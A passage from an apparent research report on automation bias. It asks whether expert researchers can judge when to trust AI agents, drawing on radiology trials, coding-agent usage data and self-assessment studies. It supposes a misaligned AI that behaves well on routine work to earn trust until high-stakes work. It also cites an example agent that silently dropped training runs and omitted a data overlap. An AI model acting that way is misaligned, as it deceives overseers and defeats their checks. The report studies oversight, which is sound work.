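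|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Expert wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The expert and the machine disagree on 26 questions. The machine is right on 18 of these (69%) and the expert on 8, so if she knows nothing else about a disagreement, she should defer. But if she always defers, she scores 90%, the same as the machine alone, and there is no reason to consult her.

She can improve on the machine only in the other 31% of disagreements, the eight questions on which she is right and it is wrong. If she recognised all eight and deferred on the rest, they would score 98% together. But she will not recognise all of them, and each time she wrongly overrules the machine she loses a correct answer. If she insists on her own view in half of the eight cases and a tenth of the 18, she gains 4 answers and loses 1.8, for a score of 92.2%. If she still insists in half of the eight but also in a quarter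 of the 18, she loses 4.5 and the score falls to 89.5%, below the machine's own 90%. To improve on the machine, she has to insist more than 2.25 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. Being good at the task doesn't guarantee this, because she also has to know which of her opinions are right.

People seem to be poor at combining their own judgement with a machine's. In the experiments in the thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants used a decision aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The aid made them more accurate, and the 85% and 96% reliable aids helped more than the 60% one, but participants' accuracy improved much less than it could have. Experts can also lose accuracy by giving machine advice too little weight (see the next section).

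The expert's opinion also helps her decide which of the machine's answers to check, even if her opinion doesn't prevail. When she and the machine agree, they are right on 72 of 74 questions, or 97%. When they disagree, the machine is wrong 31% of the time. If an error loses 40 hours and a half-hour check finds half the errors, the checking formula gives a saving of about 6 hours for checking a disagreement. Checking an agreement saves just over half an hour, barely more than the check takes. She gets this benefit only if she forms her opinion before she sees the machine's answer. If she reads that answer first and finds it convincing, her agreement may add no evidence that it is right.

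### Shared errors and misleading records

The numbers change a great deal if the expert and the machine make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, all ten of the machine's errors fall on questions that the expert also gets wrong. They then disagree on only ten questions, and the machine is right on all of them, so the expert makes the result worse whenever she overrules it. They agree on the other 90 questions and are wrong on ten of those. Their shared answer is therefore wrong 11% of the time, compared with less than 3% when their errors are independent.

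Real cases presumably lie between independence and this extreme. Some questions mislead anyone. An expert may have learned a faulty method from the same papers that went into the model's training data. Both may be biased toward the result that everyone in the project expects. The expert can't tell from the agreements alone how many errors she shares with the model, so someone has to check the agreed answers against a trustworthy source.

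The checking formula and the disagreement example also both assume that the machine's record predicts what it will do next. Even for an ordinary machine, a record is weak evidence about rare errors. If a researcher examines *n* outputs thoroughly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Three hundred clean outputs rule out an error rate much above 1%, which is enough to justify skipping the half-hour check when the loss is 40 hours. For the 10,000-hour loss, where a check is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.01%, she would need about 30,000 clean outputs, all from the same kind of work as the one she is about to accept.

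That last condition fails for a misaligned system that behaves well until the stakes are high. Its record on low-stakes work would be spotless however long she kept it, because behaving well on such work is part of how it would gain her trust. She could examine a million routine analyses and learn nothing about what it would do when asked to help train its successor. Her trust could fit everything anyone had observed and still be misplaced on high-stakes work. A developer who takes this possibility seriously has to base the amount of checking on the size of the potential loss, whatever the record, or find tests that the system cannot distinguish from real high-stakes work.

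Deferring to AI output is still reasonable for a plotting script or a routine analysis. An error there would do little harm and a deliberate flaw would achieve little, so the AI's track record is a fair guide. But researchers form their habits on this routine work, which makes up nearly all of what they see, and the attention account gives no reason to expect those habits to change when the stakes are higher.

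### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

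This may not be the decline in checking that premise 1 describes, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped the agent partway through 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. On this interpretation, new users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

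That is plausible, and it would be sensible. Approving each of several hundred small actions takes a lot of attention, and according to Anthropic's separate analysis of other companies' use of its models, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. A user who can undo nearly everything loses little by waiting. However, an action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices that it was wrong. The agent that left three bad training runs out of an analysis did nothing irreversible, but the result could still end up in a published paper.

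The interruption figures could also mean that experienced users supervise the agent little more closely than new users do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same data under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns. The rate is per turn, and a turn in which the agent never waits for approval may well contain more work. If experienced users' turns were twice as long on average, an increase from 5% to 9% would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute of work. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

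Anthropic itself offers other explanations for the trends. The default settings steer new users toward approving each step, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. Selection may play a part too, because people who reach 750 sessions found that the agent worked well enough to keep using, while those who quit after it ruined a project in the first week are not in that group. The group's rate of automatic approval could therefore rise without any individual becoming more trusting.

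Anthropic's own employees are closer to the expert researchers this report is about. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Well-calibrated users would intervene less because a lower probability of error justifies fewer checks, but complacent users would also intervene less. The higher success rate does not rule out complacency, because Anthropic had Claude classify whether each session succeeded, and Claude could easily have counted a session as a success despite a flaw that the employee overlooked.

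Another result is harder to reconcile with the checking formula. When other companies used Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks probably have a higher error rate and larger losses, so one would expect them to have more human involvement. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring the harder tasks. Both may be true. The first means that *c* grows with complexity, but a count of human involvement can't show whether it grows faster than *p* × *s* × *L*.

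Almost all the evidence on approval and interruption comes from software engineering, where a user can often run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift toward light supervision to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking an output requires the same expertise as producing it, which is the case in much research.

### Light editing

How much people change AI output before using it is another possible sign of complacency. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks, including data analysis and software design. Respondents reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% with none. They reported heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%.

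The respondents were workers of all kinds describing their own habits, so the survey provides no estimate for expert researchers. The amount of editing they reported also doesn't show how well they checked the output. One analyst might recompute the key figures in an AI-generated table from the raw data, find them correct and reword a heading. Another might reword the heading without reading the figures. Both would report a minor edit. Someone who rewrites every sentence around a wrong number would report a major revision despite having checked less than the first analyst. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of output quality.

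Acceptance is just as ambiguous. A Claude Code user who approves everything automatically may run thorough tests at the end, and one who approves each action by hand may do so without reading it.

An employer could distinguish complacency from justified trust by taking a random sample of the AI outputs that staff accepted and paying someone else to redo them from the raw data. Suppose 5% turned out to be wrong, a half-hour check would have caught half of these errors, and each error wasted 40 hours of staff time. Checking would have saved an average of one hour per output, so staff who skipped it would have been complacent by the company's standard, however busy they were. If 1% were wrong, checking would have saved an average of only 12 minutes, and the same staff would have been using their time well.

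## Whether expertise protects against following wrong advice

Premise 2 of the argument is that expertise does not reliably stop people from accepting a machine's errors. Different studies of this claim group people by years in the profession, unaided performance on the task, training in AI, or self-rated expertise. A person can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a radiologist with 20 years in the job may be a mediocre reader of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and an excellent reader may never have used AI.

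In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies of AI systems that help people make sense of data and found many contradictory results. Even among systems that all suggested one answer for the user to accept or reject, some studies found automation bias in subject experts and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions partly to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the systems' intended users. They recommend that experimenters separately report participants' knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI.

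Staff at AI developers have these kinds of expertise to differing degrees. A researcher may know a great deal about how language models fail but be a beginner at the statistics an agent has just used on her results. Whether she is protected against following wrong advice depends on whether the protection comes from knowing about language models or from knowing statistics.

### Years of experience

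Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that runs from a normal finding to near-certain cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a trade press report, gives the average experience in each group of radiologists.

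| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

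As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, so nobody knows how many they would have rated correctly by themselves. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion without question on a fixed share *w* of the mammograms, and rates the rest on her own with accuracy *u*. Then

accuracy with right advice = w + (1 − w) × u

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − w) × u

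The difference between the two is *w*. For the very experienced group, *w* is 82.3 − 45.5, or about 37%, and *u* is 0.455 / 0.632, or 72%. For the inexperienced group, *w* is 60% and *u* is 49%. On this model, experienced radiologists did better against wrong advice because they followed advice less often (lower *w*) and read more accurately when they didn't follow it (higher *u*). The model can account for the published percentages without assuming that they could tell wrong advice from right.

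The model also changes which radiologists appear to have relied too much on the suggestions. The suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so a radiologist who followed all of them would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% overall, 13 points above the model's estimate of their unaided accuracy. The very experienced scored about 71%, against an estimated 72% unaided, so the advice didn't improve their accuracy. Wrong advice misled the least experienced most often, but they also had the most to gain from deferring.

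These estimates assume that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that people either follow advice blindly or ignore it. Radiologists presumably follow a plausible suggestion more often than an absurd one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product, so its figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

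In a smaller study, the most experienced readers did no worse when the AI was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. The AI falsely reported an aneurysm in some scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false finding. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions.

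The three groups performed almost identically without AI, so the experienced readers' advantage appeared only when the AI made a false claim. Some of its false findings were harmless quirks of anatomy, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. A reader who has seen many of these can probably identify what misled the AI. But the 30 readings per group probably came from three radiologists reading ten scans each, which is too few people to establish that long experience makes anyone immune to wrong advice.

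People with years in a profession also have seniority, which may make them more willing to overrule a system, and they have habits that they formed before such systems existed. Experience does not always help, however. The more experienced pilots in Mosier's research were reportedly more prone to omission errors.

### Skill at the task

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation that comes closer to isolating the effect of skill. It compared early-stage radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, with advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. Misleading risk estimates from a language model nearly halved the early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. The advanced residents chose the right next step for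 malignant cases 88% of the time when the AI's estimate was sound and 96% of the time when it was misleading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These advanced residents had far fewer years of experience than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, yet wrong advice does not seem to have reduced their accuracy. Recent, concentrated practice at the task may therefore protect people better than a long career, though the two experiments used different advice and different cases. Some of the early-stage residents' errors also reflected limited skill more than automation bias, since they put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category even when the advice was sound.

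Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured skill directly and reached a less reassuring result. They reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancers, once with a computer aid and once without. The aid, an older form of AI that US regulators approved in 1998, only marked suspicious regions on a digitised film. The original researchers had found that it made no significant difference overall.

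Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that this average concealed a benefit to some readers and harm to others. They scored each reader's unaided skill as

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader sends for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that she leaves alone. A reader who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The difficulty of a cancer was the share of readers who had missed it unaided. The researchers then estimated, for each level of skill and difficulty, how the computer's marks changed a reader's chance of catching the cancer.

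With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The 14.5-point fall is large, but it amounts to about 13 fewer catches among six people. The six best readers, working unaided, had caught the difficult cancers in 36 of 89 recorded readings (40%), compared with 193 of 659 (29%) for everyone else. The fall would bring them down to about 26%, slightly below the other readers' unaided rate, so the marks would have erased their advantage.

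The result from six readers and 13 catches is weak evidence for two further reasons. First, Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between skilled and less skilled readers, and between easy and difficult cancers, after seeing where their model showed an effect, so a confidence interval calculated afterwards overstates the certainty. Second, the six were selected because they scored well unaided, and people who score unusually well once tend to do a little worse the next time, because their first score included some luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck played much part, because readers' skill scores had no statistically significant correlation with their sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, which is close enough to significance to leave the question open. Ranking the readers on half of the cases and measuring the effect of the marks on the other half would have been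 a better test.

The analysis is exploratory and is best read as evidence that an aid can harm its most skilled users even when it makes no difference on average. Evaluating a coding agent by the average performance of the staff who use it could miss the same kind of harm.

The probable cause is that the computer missed most of the difficult cancers, correctly marking only 4 of 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. A skilled reader who sees a faint irregularity that the computer hasn't marked may dismiss it. This explanation remains a guess because when Povyakalo and colleagues separated the cancers that the computer had marked correctly from the rest, they found no significant effect on skilled readers for either group of cancers.

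Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham has since found a much larger effect when a current commercial system fails to mark a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten mammography readers first worked without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers the AI did not mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, this one included unaided readings, so the fall measures how much sensitivity readers lost by having the AI. The article does not break down the results by experience or skill.

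Chen's team also tracked the readers' eyes, which Skitka could not do with her students. On those cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%, while their sensitivity fell by nearly half. Either the small drop was concentrated on the spots that mattered, or readers often looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If the second explanation is right, telling experts to look at everything would help little.

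The AI's false alarms did not make these readers less accurate. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked when they used it, compared with 21% when they did not. With the AI, they evidently rejected many of its false marks and made fewer false marks of their own.

### Experts who reject good advice

Experts who protect themselves from wrong advice by discounting all advice lose accuracy when the machine is right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 research by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. It also cites a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice more easily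 misled novices. The same reluctance to defer could explain both results.

Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment concerns people who consider themselves experts. They asked 455 online participants to rate their financial skill and then make eight decisions on topics such as retirement planning and credit cards. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, which was always sound, and could then change their answer. The researchers classed the 115 participants with the highest self-ratings as "perceived experts", without requiring any credential.

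Among participants whose AI advised on every decision, perceived experts switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time in the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Some of the perceived experts' refusals were harmless, because each question had two good answers and the AI recommended the other one to anyone who had already picked one of them. But after the researchers adjusted for whether the first answer was good, the participant's confidence in it and several other factors, the perceived experts' odds of accepting were still only about a third of everyone else's, so being right more often at the start does not account for the difference.

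Wolczynski and colleagues gave other participants an AI that withheld its advice on two of the earlier decisions, and told them it would offer advice when its input was likely to be beneficial. Acceptance of its later advice rose to 53.3% among perceived experts and fell to 68.1% among everyone else. The researchers attributed the rise to being spared the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendation against one's own opinion.

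The AI withheld advice at random, so the advice that remained was no better than before. Confident users became more receptive because the system seemed selective. This helped them in the experiment, where none of the advice was wrong, but if the AI had made mistakes, they might have accepted more of those too. An agent that reports only a few concerns about a long analysis could also make a skilled researcher more receptive, whether or not it picks the right concerns.

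In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose. Half could use a language model, which newer ones have long since surpassed, alongside their usual resources. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians with the model missed an opportunity to improve their diagnoses, since the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

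The physicians may have read good suggestions and overruled them, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. Only the first is under-reliance in this report's sense. In either case, the physicians did not get the full benefit of the model despite their professional training.

### Knowledge of AI

Staff at AI developers can claim to know more than radiologists about how AI systems go wrong. The most direct test of whether such knowledge protects against wrong advice is a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases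 and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which was already widely used at the time. Half received the model's real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors had no effect on the other three, the effect on the flawed cases must have been about twice as large, or some 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. It was probably larger still among the physicians who read the recommendations, since consulting them was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% did.

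The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial couldn't measure whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice, who did worse than those with good advice, may have done no worse than they would have alone.

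The earlier results for Dissanayake's programmers and the Greek teachers also give no sign that familiarity with AI or confidence with technology protects anyone.

These experiments concern general knowledge of AI or general comfort with it, while defenders of research staff have in mind familiarity with one agent's failures. A course on language models might teach a physician that they invent facts, but not that the model she uses confuses two particular diseases in older patients. None of the experiments gave people a record of one model's specific failures and then tested whether they used it. That kind of knowledge is the most likely to help, but it goes out of date whenever the developer replaces the model.

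Dratsch has proposed an approach between the two. In an interview with RSNA, the radiologists' society whose journal published his study, he suggested showing the system's probability for each output and teaching users how it produces those outputs. If the system assigns lower probabilities to its wrong outputs, the probabilities would direct a user's attention to particular cases, which a general course cannot do.

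### Expertise in coding sessions

The largest body of data on expertise and coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating ignores job titles, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and notices the case the script gets wrong.

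Anthropic's strictest measure of a good outcome is verified success, which requires both that Claude judges the user to have achieved their goal and that the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matches the task. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value, subject and date, and found that novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and users from intermediate level upward in 28–33%. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

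Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Job title was therefore a poor substitute for knowledge of the task in these sessions, which is consistent with the contrast between the breast imaging residents and the veteran radiologists.

In these data, expertise also helped when something visibly went wrong. In sessions with failed tests, error messages, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

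Anthropic's method would record a verified success even if an agent left three bad training runs out of an analysis and nobody noticed, as long as the script ran, the tests passed and the researcher saved the result. An expert who caught the error might even look worse, since her objection would count as a sign of trouble. The figures therefore measure how well people get an agent to finish a task, but provide very little evidence about whether they accept its mistakes.

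Claude's ratings of expertise and success also depend partly on the same behavior. Claude judged expertise by how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who asks for tests will therefore seem more expert, and her session is more likely to contain passing tests, which count as evidence of success. Anthropic also counts a user's explicit approval as a sign of success, so a user who wrongly believes the work is fine can help it get rated as successful. Anthropic says it can't observe whether anybody later used or discarded the code.

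Experts also gave the agent more to do. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from the sort of work experts bring. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale brought 9% more actions and 13% more words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the words, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the raw figures.

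For anyone reviewing the output, though, the raw volume is what matters. An expert who reads 600 words after each instruction covers less than a fifth of what her agent wrote, while a novice who reads the same amount covers everything. The expert's skill may raise *d*, the share of errors she finds in what she examines, but her way of working lowers *c*, the share of the output she examines. If a novice reads all of the output and finds 15% of the errors, an expert who reads a fifth would have to find 75% of the errors in that part to catch the same share overall. She can catch more by choosing what to read, and her knowledge of the task should help her choose well.

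### Why the results differ

Difficulty explains some of the disagreement. On the easier cancers in Povyakalo's data, the most skilled readers and the rest were almost equally good unaided (92% and 90%), so greater skill gave little advantage. The skilled readers' losses came on cancers that even they missed more often than not. An expert working at the limit of her ability is in much the same position as a novice on an ordinary case, because she is unsure of her own opinion and the machine gives a definite one. Much research happens at that limit, so an AI developer's most capable staff may get most of the agent's advice on problems where their skill protects them least.

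But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In the aneurysm study, all three groups found the scans about equally hard when they worked alone, but the false findings swayed them to very different degrees. If that result holds up with more than a handful of readers, experts have an advantage beyond being more likely to know the answer. They may be better at judging a specific claim when they are given one.

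Confidence is an obvious candidate. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings than the others, and Wolczynski's perceived experts clung to their answers. Confidence alone, however, makes people reject right and wrong advice alike. It would look like protection in an experiment with many planted errors and like stubbornness in one with none. Dratsch used wrong advice on 30% of the test mammograms and Wolczynski and colleagues used none, so the same trait could have produced the resistance in the first experiment and the lost opportunities in the second. To find out whether experts discriminate between good and bad advice, an experimenter has to give the same people both, and record their answers without advice as well. (Whether experts can judge their own reliance accurately is the subject of the next section.)

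Incentives might also matter, but none of these experiments varied what participants stood to gain or lose. Missing a cancer does more harm than ordering an unnecessary test, so an unsure radiologist can sensibly become more suspicious when an AI flags a problem, even if she half expects the flag to be wrong. That fits Dratsch's finding that inexperienced readers were significantly more biased than the others when the AI suggested too *high* a rating, and it fits the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study. It does not explain why Chen's readers missed cancers that the AI had not flagged, because caution should have led them to flag those cancers themselves. Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, although accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant benefit in the experiments on pilots.

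Whether experts answer before seeing the AI's output may matter more than any of these factors. Wolczynski and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and the perceived experts mostly kept theirs. Dratsch's radiologists could see the AI's suggestion while rating, and even the best of them often followed it when it was wrong. An opinion formed long before seems to help little. Chen's readers had judged the same cases six weeks earlier and still lost 32 points of sensitivity, presumably because they had forgotten their earlier judgments.

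These experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about order. A proper test would randomly assign experts to commit to an answer before or after seeing the advice, and would include both right and wrong advice. There is still a reason to expect committing first to help. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people with more knowledge of the subject rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can reach a decision from the raw data. An expert who does this can compare the machine's answer with her own, but one who starts from the machine's answer may never use her own knowledge.

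### When expertise helps

Expertise seems to help most when the AI output contains a specific claim that the expert can check against available evidence, and when the expert has recent practice with claims of that kind. The very experienced aneurysm readers met both conditions. The agent's statement in the opening example that three training runs crashed is also a claim that can be checked. Someone who has read hundreds of logs can open the log of one of those runs and see within a minute that it finished normally.

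A definite claim does not help experts catch an error if the evidence cannot settle whether the claim is true. The suggested ratings in Dratsch's study were as explicit as an AI's report of an aneurysm, but rating on a graded scale takes judgement, and no single feature shows that a rating is wrong. An agent's statement that a four-point gain is "meaningful", or that a baseline is fair, is more like one of those ratings than a claim about the crashed runs.

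Expertise appears to protect much less against problems the AI fails to flag. Chen's professional readers dismissed many of the computer's false marks but missed cancers it had not marked, and Povyakalo's best readers did worse with the computer's help on cancers it mostly left unmarked. The agent in the example made this type of error when it failed to mention the overlap between the test questions and the new training data. A written list of things to check regardless of what the agent reports would mean an expert didn't have to remember them, although it could cover only problems somebody has thought of.

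The researcher also has to be better than the AI at the task, or at least have information it lacks. As agents improve, her unaided judgement will beat theirs on fewer tasks. She can still contribute separate evidence, such as a log she has read or a number she has recomputed.

A researcher can keep her judgement separate from the agent's by writing down the answer she expects before she opens its report. She could note in a couple of minutes which runs she would exclude and how large a gain she would find believable. Repeating the whole analysis first would give her a firmer opinion, but it would use up the time that the agent was supposed to save.

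## Whether experts notice their reliance and keep their skill

Experts can correct for a machine's influence only if they notice it and keep their skill. Research staff who say they know when to trust an agent are claiming to notice its influence, and they usually assume they will keep their skill.

### Rejecting a suggestion and noticing its influence

Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for comments on her grant proposals. She isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active" and she feels free to ignore the comments. Requarth accepts that she can spot a comment that gets the science wrong, but argues that noticing a shift in her view of the whole problem is a different ability. When AI criticises one part of a draft, the author starts thinking about that part, even if she rejects the suggested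 fix.

Suppose the agent in the opening example suggests repeating the comparison five more times to see whether the four-point gain holds up. The researcher overrules it and decides that three repeats are enough. But she is now thinking about whether the gain is statistically solid, and she may be even less likely to ask whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. She can make this omission error without accepting anything the agent suggested.

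Requarth's best evidence is an experiment with estate agents who averaged seven to nine years' experience. Manipulated listing prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. In a second experiment, people wrote essays on contested topics with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the suggestions, most of them didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

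An asking price normally carries some information about what a house is worth, so the estate agents had some reason to use it. Their denial that it influenced them is worrying, because people can't correct for an influence they don't believe in. A shift in framing can also be an improvement, which is why people ask colleagues for comments. But if all of a company's researchers consult the same model, their views may shift in the same direction, leaving them less able to correct each other.

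Requarth acknowledges that nobody has tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He says scientific training may offer some protection, but that any group claiming to be an exception should have to prove it. That is a sensible default, but it rests on evidence about other people. An experimenter could test it by giving each researcher one of several versions of an agent's report, having them list their open questions before and after reading it, and then asking whether it had influenced them.

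### Knowledge of AI and self-assessment

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know how well they are doing when they work with AI. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5 right.

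Participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21 in this study and 0.20 in a second one, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. A correlation can't establish Requarth's conclusion that knowledge of AI "degraded" people's awareness of their own performance. Participants rated their own knowledge, and someone who overrates her knowledge of AI may overrate her test score for the same reason. The result doesn't support the idea that people who know more about AI judge their own work with it better. But the questionnaire was designed for non-experts, so the result is only weak evidence about people who build language models for a living.

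The second study included a group who worked without AI, and all participants could earn a small bonus for estimating their score accurately. The AI group overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions and the unaided group by 3.9, so AI made no clear difference to how much people overestimated themselves.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In the first study, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, choosing the one with the higher confidence rating would identify the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. People who checked only the answers they felt unsure about would miss many of their errors.

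Most participants knew that they were relying on ChatGPT. In the first study, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers. This was reasonable, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 and unaided people about 9.5. But participants misjudged how good the resulting answers were.

### Forecast, belief and measurement

Experienced programmers can misjudge how AI affects their work, even on projects they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was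 allowed, they could use any tool or none.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would reduce task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced task time by 20%, but it had actually increased task time by 19%.

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists forecast a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, forecast 38%. The machine learning experts' knowledge of AI gave them no visible advantage, although they were predicting other people's speed rather than their own.

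The developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare times on the same task. But the measured times came from their own records, so each developer could have checked her impression by comparing her averages, though with about 15 tasks each the comparison would have been noisy. Some people may judge their speed by how much code appears. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), which covered 868 scientists who program, found that the strongest predictor of how productive they felt was the number of lines of AI code they usually accepted at once.

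The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it doesn't show that they accepted faulty work. The projects in the trial had strict review, and Becker and colleagues say that the accepted code rarely contained mistakes. A developer who spends an extra 20 minutes checking the AI's code is slower, but her code may be better for it.

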